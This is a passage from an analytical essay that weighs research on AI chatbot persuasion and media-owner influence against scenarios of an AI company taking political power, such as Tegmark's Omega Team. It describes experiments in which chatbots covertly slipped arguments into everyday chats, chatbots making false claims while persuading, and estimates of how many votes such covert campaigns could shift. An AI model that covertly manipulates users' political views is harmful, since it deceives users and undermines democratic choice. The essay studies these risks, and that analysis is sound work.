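| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinion by 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments the estimate includes. None of the 275 crowd workers and debaters matched the AI's average. Of the volunteers who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

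These results show that an AI can learn to persuade, at least in writing. They are less relevant to the objection about Napoleon, because the experiment removed the human persuaders' faces, voices and reputations, which are what people respond to according to that objection. Canvassers normally work in person, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might lose its advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

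Other experiments suggest that an AI's lack of standing does little to make it less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told people that it was an AI or that it was human. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

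But people can agree with a policy without following a leader. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that talking to an AI that argued against their views left people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but talking to one that argued for their views didn't make them more confident. If that holds generally, a company would find it easier to weaken its opponents' convictions than to create devoted supporters.

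### Speed, facts and errors

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from how much it could write. It sent nearly 300 words in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

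The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims changed more minds, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups. The experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of length, or show why extra claims help. People may find more arguments that appeal to them, or may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

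*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study later published in Science, found the same pattern. The researchers had 19 AI models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or provide facts. Asking for facts worked best and made the models 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. Giving the AI personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, although many people fear tailored messages most.

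When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. But about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

The errors seem to be a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of accurate ones.

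Listeners rarely notice false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the volunteer thought the partner had lied. A company could therefore get away with errors in private chats. Broadcasting them on a news channel would be riskier, because competitors could check every claim and the Omega Team's channels depend on a reputation for accuracy.

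### How much a better AI helps

The plans assume that the company with the best AI will also be the best at persuasion. The evidence for this is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much adds 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

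Rivals can also train for persuasion cheaply. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change minds. A small open model that used these predictions to pick its replies improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a leading model from the year before. So a developer's lead in general ability might give it only a small lead in persuasion, and a group with little money could get most of the benefit.

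Newer models seem to be more persuasive. Chen and his co-authors found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer chatbots were more persuasive than such advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested.

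An AI that already writes 300 words at a time can't become much more persuasive by writing more, because people can only read so fast. A superintelligence would have to choose better arguments, and none of these experiments shows how much that would help.

The company in Tegmark's story also relies on films and television, where viewers can't answer back. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message written by an AI moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages. A broadcaster might therefore lose only about a third of the effect, and it can reach far more people, although none of these studies tested a film.

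### Signatures, donations and votes

Changing people's opinions helps a company seeking power only if people act on them. In the fourth experiment with human experts, each volunteer received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by about 7p, a ratio of more than three. The ratio was nearly three in the June version of the paper. The canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the difference of about 15p is more reliable than the ratio.

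Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Chatting with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still increased them.

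Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A company trying to win an election would therefore need one kind of message to weaken its opponents' views and another to get its supporters to vote.

Chatbots change people's views of candidates less than their views of policies. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. According to Vargiu and Nai, each conversation moved support by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more than an average political advertisement does. Conversations in Massachusetts about legalising psychedelic drugs had an effect of over 10 points. The chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-wing ones, even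 though the researchers had told them all to stick to facts.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Most people also already have firm opinions about Donald Trump, so AI persuasion might help a little-known candidate more. The Omega Team spends years promoting policies before it supports any parties, which fits these findings.

### How long the change lasts

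Most of the effect fades, but some of it lasts longer than sceptics might expect.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), college fees | 5 weeks | About 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policies | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

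The last row comes from 2,782 people who answered the questions again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. A company with a plan that takes years therefore couldn't rely on a single conversation. It would have to keep repeating its message, but these studies measured only the effect of one conversation.

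### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all the experiments above, people agreed to discuss politics with someone who was trying to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion forces people to see the message. A company that wants to influence its users without their noticing can't force them to see its message.

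Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion. They built a chatbot with common features such as web search and voice, and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot during that time, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

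The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ. If the question had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

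The chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations. Only a third of the people it was meant to persuade saw a mention in the first five weeks, so the researchers added an economics story to the news page and suggested economic topics to everyone. Even so, 40% never saw one. The researchers had picked UBI because it comes up easily, whereas only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion.

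The mentions were also weak. A typical one was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about UBI in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions changed no more than the others' did.

Comparing 1 point with 21 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden mentions were weeks old. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, about 8 points would remain. Among people whose conversations had given the AI an opening to bring up UBI in the last 24 hours, the hidden arguments had an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people weren't chosen at random.

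This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the small nudges that readers of Kastner's scenario argued about. It counts against both his scenario and the Apex scenario, which depend on AI systems slightly biasing what they tell people. It is less relevant to the Omega Team, which argues its case openly in documentaries and hides only who paid for them.

People who had the biased chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and less willing to recommend it. They used it just as much, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to keep using it that ordinary customers lack. Suspicion may also make a chatbot's arguments less effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was worse at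 correcting people's mistakes about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

The researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and told it to be subtle. A determined company could also train its model to persuade, have it favour certain sources, or bias its answers to political questions that users raise themselves. But elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures quoted in the study. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would raise the subject about once in 20 weeks. Broader questions of politics and policy made up almost 6%, or about one conversation every 12 days, so a company would have more chances to influence opinion on issues than on candidates.

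### From an effect to an election result

A rough estimate of the votes a campaign gains is:

people reached × effect × share of the effect that lasts − votes gained by the other side

The total effect of AI persuasion is often limited most by the number of people reached. Chen and his co-authors advertised a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they would change about 57,000 votes.

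They estimated that a vote won by a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a vote won by video advertising. The video figure assumes that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer was 14%, which would cut the cost of a vote won by video to about $7, far less than the chatbot's. They made no such reduction to the chatbot's effect.

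An AI company can reach its existing users without advertising. Suppose 100 million people vote in a referendum, of whom 40 million use the company's chatbot and another 30 million use a rival's. The company can invite its users to a political conversation and get the same 0.9% response, or it can slip arguments into ordinary chats. The last column shows the result if it somehow gets every user to have an open conversation. The final row shows the result in each case if the rival does the same for the other side and is equally persuasive.

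| | Invitation to talk | Hidden arguments | Open conversation with every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 360,000 | 40 million | 40 million |
| Effect | 21 points | 1 point | 21 points |
| Share left on voting day | 40% | All of it | 40% |
| Votes gained | 30,000 | 400,000 | 3.4 million |
| Votes left after the rival's campaign | 7,600 | 100,000 | 840,000 |

The estimated effect of the hidden arguments does not need to be reduced to account for fading, because Velez and colleagues measured it at the end of the eight weeks and the company could keep arguing until voting day.

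They win about 13 times as many votes as the invitation, even though each has a tiny effect. This complicates the study's conclusion that a company needs open persuasion to achieve much. Changing one person's mind does require open persuasion, but a small bias that reaches everyone can win more votes than a strong argument that few people hear. The researchers say that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

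Still, 400,000 votes would reverse the result only if the losing side had at least 49.6% of the vote. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from the company losing 640,000 votes to it gaining about 1.5 million.

An open conversation with every user could reverse a result of 53 to 47. Paying for these conversations wouldn't be difficult. Chen and his co-authors paid about $2.64 per conversation when they offered people $1 to take part, so 40 million conversations would cost about $106 million, less than a day of Anthropic's revenue. It is much less likely that 40 million people would accept the offer, and nobody could keep it secret.

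The table also uses a policy on which many people have no firm view. With Lin's figures for presidential candidates (an effect of about 2.5 points, a third of which lasts), an open conversation with every user would gain about 330,000 votes rather than 3.4 million. Even that is probably too high, because it assumes that each one-point shift on a scale of support gains one vote per hundred people.

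None of these totals comes close to the Omega Team's landslides. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results soon, and worries more that it will gradually reduce people's trust in institutions. The calculation supports his view of elections for a single campaign, but it can't rule out a larger change from years of messages about many issues, because no experiment has lasted that long. The eight-week study found no clear sign that effects built up from week to week.

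### Elections, rival AIs and officials

Most of these results come from people who signed up for paid surveys and read what the AI wrote because they were paid to. Chen and his co-authors noticed that these participants engaged with the chatbot more than people who came through Meta. The participants also had little at stake. Giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition is easier than voting against one's party, and during an election campaign voters also hear from friends, opponents and the news, which a 14-minute chat leaves out.

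Participants in these experiments also heard from only one persuader. If two equally good AIs argued with the same person, their effects might cancel out, as the final row of the table assumes. Or the side with the better evidence might win, because its AI would have more true facts to use. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a third possibility, that both sides use AI from the same few companies. Those companies could then influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for, without trying to persuade anyone themselves. That would suit a developer better than running its own campaign, but it wouldn't work if one side could switch to an open model. In a test by Velez and colleagues, DeepSeek's open V3.2 model had about 70% of the effect of Claude Sonnet 5.

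These experiments also don't fill the gap that a reader of Kastner's scenario pointed out, since none of them tried to get a specific official to make a specific decision. An average effect of 13 points on the public is very weak evidence of how an AI would affect a minister who has already announced a position and could lose their job by changing it. But an AI that advises the minister every day has months to learn what they want, rather than the few minutes a stranger has in a text chat.

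## What media and platform owners have achieved: natural experiments and field studies

The longest persuasion experiment ran for eight weeks, but some media owners have had decades to persuade the same audience. Their influence is harder to measure than a chatbot's because people choose what they watch. In 2000, 37.5% of people who had recently watched Fox News called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Fox might have converted some of its viewers, or Republicans might already have preferred it.

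Natural experiments avoid this problem. Economists look for cases where something other than politics determined which places could watch a channel. They then compare how people voted in places with and without it, and check that the two groups of places were similar before it arrived.

### Fox News, town by town

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, with political coverage well to the right of the other main television networks. Most American towns had a single cable company with room for a limited number of channels, so Fox had to persuade each company to carry it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000, AT&T's cable business offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which had signed a deal later, offered it in only 7.5%. Neighbouring towns could therefore get the channel years apart for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

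DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns that had Fox News by 2000 than in similar towns that didn't. The two groups' votes had shifted similarly from 1988 to 1992 and from 1992 to 1996, so the towns with Fox hadn't already been turning more Republican than the others.

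About 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. That is small compared with the overall shift of 3.5 points in these towns between the two elections. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so Fox News probably decided the result.

Fox News's measured persuasiveness depends on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched it in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded watching for a full half-hour in a week-long diary. Fox convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the first group counts as its audience, and 11% to 28% if only the second does.

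Fox also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it hardly covered most of those races. DellaVigna and Kaplan think it moved people's general politics to the right as well as improving their opinion of Bush. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. It hadn't shrunk by 2004, whereas the effect of a single conversation with a chatbot mostly fades within months. An earlier draft of the study found no effect, so the estimate may be sensitive to the data and methods.

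Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used a different source of chance variation, the channel number that each cable company gave Fox News, since people watch channels with low numbers more. They estimated that removing Fox would have reduced the Republican vote share by about half a percentage point in 2000 but by more than six points in 2008, when it had many more viewers. The 2008 figure relies on a model of how viewers' opinions change over several years, so it is less direct evidence than a comparison between towns. If it is right, the early studies greatly underestimate the influence a popular channel can have once it has had time to grow.

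### NTV, the only independent channel

The Russian television channel NTV had a much larger effect. It belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky and was the only national channel independent of the government at the December 1999 parliamentary election. Its signal reached three quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas that could receive it with areas that could not.

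NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. This changed the gap between the two sides by about 15 points, compared with roughly 1 point for Fox News in the towns that had it in 2000. NTV also reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

The obvious explanation is that NTV's viewers heard political news that no other national channel broadcast, while Fox competed with several networks and CNN. Findings in a 2009 version of Enikolopov and colleagues' paper support this. NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more effect on pensioners, who watched a lot of television. NTV viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had the same voting intentions a month earlier.

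A company might gain the most influence in countries where the government controls the news. The Omega Team gives up this advantage at first, because its channels in those countries comply with censors until well established.

### Mediaset, where the cartoons came first

The closest real match to the Omega Team's plan is Silvio Berlusconi's television company, later called Mediaset. Italian law allowed private television from 1976, but only at the local level. Berlusconi launched Canale 5 in 1980 by having local stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time, and bought two rival networks between 1982 and 1984. His channels showed soap operas, cartoons, sport, films and quiz shows, while the public broadcaster, RAI, concentrated on news and education. By 1987 Mediaset had about as many viewers as RAI.

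Berlusconi's television channels began broadcasting news only in 1991, and he launched his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993. He won the general election three months later and became prime minister. The Omega Team follows the same order more quickly, adding news after about a year and using it for persuasion after another year.

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, examined whether Mediaset's years of pure entertainment had helped its owner, Silvio Berlusconi, in politics. In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good Mediaset signal. The researchers used the location, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters to calculate the signal in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities, both as it was and as it would have been without hills and mountains in the way. They controlled for the unobstructed signal and for the terrain itself, which let them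 compare places in the same area where the landscape happened to block different amounts of the signal.

Places with early access to Mediaset gave Forza Italia about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994. Their head start was only a few years, since 98% of the population could watch Mediaset by the end of 1990, but they still voted slightly more for Berlusconi in 2008. The effect was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when the channels arrived, the two age groups that watched the most television.

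Durante and colleagues found different explanations for the two groups. The older viewers became attached to Mediaset and later watched its news, which strongly favoured Berlusconi. The children grew up to do worse on numeracy and literacy tests and take less interest in politics. Forza Italia was most popular among less educated and less engaged voters, and Berlusconi used simpler language than other politicians.

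But by 2013 the effect on Forza Italia's vote had disappeared, and the places with early access gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a rival party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. Years of light entertainment seem to have made people more receptive to populists in general, and Berlusconi couldn't control which of them benefited. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) likewise concludes that Mediaset changed people's values more than their politics.

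The study can't measure how many votes Berlusconi gained in total from owning three national channels, because it compares people who got the channels early with people who got them slightly later. The total could be much larger than 1 point. Berlusconi said he had no plans to enter politics until 1992, so by his account he wasn't using the channels to prepare voters before then. A company that designed its shows for a political purpose from the start might do better, though nobody has tested that over a period of years.

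### An upper limit on a media owner's power

These studies measure what owners achieved, but the economist Andrea Prat asked how much they could achieve in the worst case. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased.

His measure uses attention share, which he calculates from the number of news sources each voter uses, not the time spent on them. A voter with one source gives it a 100% share, and a voter with four gives each 25%. An owner's attention share, a, is the share that goes to the owner's outlets, averaged across all voters.

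Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, derive the limit for an election with two candidates. Suppose that one of them would get a share s of the vote after unbiased reporting. The owner then puts all its outlets behind the other candidate and wins over a share of voters equal to a. The first candidate keeps (1 − a) × s. The owner can just force a tie if:

(1 − a) × s = ½

The first candidate was ahead by 2s − 1, so the largest gap the owner can close is:

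a / (1 − a)

An owner with an attention share of 25%, for example, could take a quarter of the votes from a candidate heading for 66.7%, which would leave the candidate with 50% and close a gap of 33 points.

This assumes that every voter believes whatever the outlets report. If only a fraction ν of voters are this naive and nobody else is affected, the limit becomes νa / (1 − νa). The table gives the largest gap in percentage points. The last column uses a naive share of 9%. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, obtained this figure by fitting the model to the Fox News study.

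| Attention share | All voters naive | 25% naive | 9% naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 33 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 67 | 11 | 3.7 |

The columns differ so much that the formula is a poor guide to real power unless one knows how gullible voters are. In the 2015 version, News Corp, Murdoch's company, had an attention share of about 18% in 2012. That gave it a limit of 22 points, enough to reverse almost any American presidential election. If 9% of voters are naive, the same share closes a gap of only 1.6 points. On this more realistic basis, Prat estimates that News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. He assumes that newspapers have no effect, because two studies of the press had found none.

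The 9% figure comes from a country with many competing channels and would probably be too low for a country without them. If 9% of voters are naive, even an owner of every outlet could close a gap of only 10 points. NTV changed the gap by about 15 points, although it was only one part of Russia's media. Voters who hear from only one side have fewer ways to notice a bias, so the share of naive voters may rise with the owner's attention share.

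Kennedy and Prat calculated attention shares from a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the average country, the most powerful organisation had a share of about 12%. The BBC had the highest share, 34% in Britain. Facebook was among the three most powerful organisations in 14 countries. Its owner, Meta, now also develops AI and, like ByteDance, already has an audience.

An AI assistant could quickly gain a large attention share. If every voter followed three news sources and added the same assistant as a fourth, its developer's share would be 25%. That figure overstates the developer's power, because Prat's measure gives an assistant that someone rarely asks about politics the same weight as a news channel they watch every evening.

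Other assumptions also favour the owner: voters don't leave when the outlets become biased, other outlets don't respond, and the owner doesn't care about losing money or its reputation. The Omega Team doesn't need to profit from news, so the last assumption fits it better than it fits most companies. Its hidden ownership would also mislead anyone calculating its power. Kennedy and Prat added together all the outlets with a common owner, but they could identify owners only from public information and by asking experts. They would have counted the team's left-wing and right-wing channels as two smaller organisations.

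### What feeds do to the people who read them

A platform owner can influence people by choosing which posts they see from friends and strangers, without publishing anything. Researchers working with Meta studied this during the 2020 American presidential election and found surprisingly little effect.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, in place of the usual algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The cut had no measurable effect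 on any of eight attitudes, including how people rated the candidates and how extreme their views were.

The newest study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. The researchers worked without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, when Elon Musk had owned the platform for less than a year. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

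| | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 |

All three effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. The first group has only about 1,200 people, so its estimates are imprecise. The 4.7-point effect could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7.

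The researchers think the difference arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and less than half as many posts from news organisations. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users switched to a chronological feed. Most people in the Meta study had probably followed similar suggestions for years before anyone switched off the algorithm. A law that only let users turn off the algorithm might therefore come too late to undo its influence.

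Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in some way the survey missed. Across all the questions about policy and current events, opinion moved by 0.12 standard deviations, about three and a half times the effect of the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks. The two studies measured different opinions, so the ratio is rough. Turning the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with.

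The experiment doesn't show that Musk ordered the bias. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. The algorithm also selects posts that get about five times as many likes, so some of the bias may come from favouring posts that people react to. The experiment also took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and the company may have changed the algorithm since.

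Other researchers have deliberately changed people's attitudes by reordering their social media feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in users' X feeds, which changed how those users felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ways of reordering feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reduced polarisation. These researchers wanted to make people less hostile, but a platform owner could use the same tools for other purposes.

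All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiments therefore miss how an algorithm affects what people write. If angry posts get more readers, people will write more of them, and those posts will reach the comparison group too. The full effect of an algorithm on a country could be larger than any of these studies can detect.

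### Grok and Grokipedia

Musk also owns an AI developer, xAI, which took over X in 2025. He openly wants a different political slant from the one he sees elsewhere. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) quotes his 2024 appeal to "Stop donating to Wokepedia until they restore balance to their editing authority". In October 2025, xAI launched an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, with about 885,000 articles written by its Grok model.

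*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) examined 2,056 Grokipedia articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial. About 93% lacked the licence notice that seems to mark articles Grok adapted closely from Wikipedia, a much higher share than in Grokipedia as a whole. Some of the rewriting was obviously slanted. Wikipedia's article on masculism cites many scholars who consider the movement anti-feminist or misogynist, while Grokipedia's describes the movement's main claims as based on "verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone".

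*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), the largest comparison of politicians' biographies, found a more complicated pattern. It used a language classifier to estimate how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier rates its author as almost certainly conservative.

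In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republican politicians, but for only 53% of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had more right-leaning biographies on both sites, but a given difference in conservatism went with about twice as large a difference in slant on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were further to the left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

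Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. That is mostly right, but their fitted line isn't centred. On their scale, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), a politician at 0 still gets a biography shifted to the right. The shift is leftward only for politicians below about −0.3.

They also tested for favouritism. Musk's political organisation, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. These Republicans' biographies had moved right by 0.172 on the classifier's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races on which it had spent nothing. The difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of this size could miss slight favouritism, but probably not a large amount.

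The main weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a conservative's side from describing a conservative's views at greater length. None of these three studies measured whether Grokipedia changed its readers' opinions. Grokipedia may reach more people through other AI systems, which had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026.

The Grok chatbot's answers have changed too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its answers to the first question. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of the users who described themselves as strongly liberal, and also answered conservatives more often. The change fits Musk's public statements, but the audit can't show why it happened. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 tests, because that model is no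 longer available.

In one case, somebody inside the company clearly did interfere. For several hours in May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions on X brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the model's instructions without permission. Users noticed the off-topic replies almost immediately, so this was a poor way to influence them. But the incident shows that one person with access can change what a chatbot tells millions of people.

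xAI's official instructions sound neutral. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces those for Grok 4, which tell it to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demands a partisan answer. Such instructions are only part of what determines a model's answers. Training matters as well, and outsiders can't read a bias from training in the way they can read an instruction.

A company seeking political control would presumably want its AI to push everyone in the same direction. Researchers have found that Grok instead tends to echo existing political leanings. Grokipedia exaggerates each politician's own side, and in the 2026 audit, Grok was the only system whose answers about gun control reflected what the user had earlier said about abortion. That may make politics more bitter, but it wouldn't win elections for a particular party.

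### AI developers that buy media

OpenAI bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business, in April 2026. Two former entrepreneurs present the show for three hours every weekday. OpenAI paid more than $100 million, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026). That is about 20 times the show's 2025 revenue, which was $5 million according to *OpenAI shifts strategy with acquisition of tech news network TBPN*. OpenAI also planned to wind down the show's advertising, so the show, like the Omega Team's news channels, would no longer have to cover its own costs.

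TBPN's audience is tiny by television standards. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) counts about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. Even if every follower on X were an American voter with no other source of news, TBPN would have an attention share of about 0.1%, and by Prat's formula it could close a gap of about 0.1 points. But its viewers include founders, investors and executives, whose opinions about AI matter more to OpenAI than a typical voter's.

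OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN, the tech talk show it acquired, would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. The same announcement placed TBPN in OpenAI's strategy department, under the executive Chris Lehane, and said the presenters would help with the company's communications. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the presenters "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

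Columbia Journalism Review argues that the show's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. This is a critic's judgement. Testing whether the sale changed the coverage would require comparing the show's coverage of OpenAI before and after the sale with its coverage of rivals, because the presenters already liked the industry before OpenAI paid them. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that people may take the show less seriously if it starts to look like a company mouthpiece.

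*Media Capture* (2026), by the campaign group MediaJustice, makes the broader claim that technology billionaires are buying up news outlets to control what counts as news. Its largest example is Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. David Ellison runs Paramount with money from his father, Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle. Oracle supplies data centres to AI companies but isn't a leading developer of AI models. The deal would put CNN and CBS News under one owner and increase that owner's attention share, but that doesn't mean the owner would use them to benefit AI companies.

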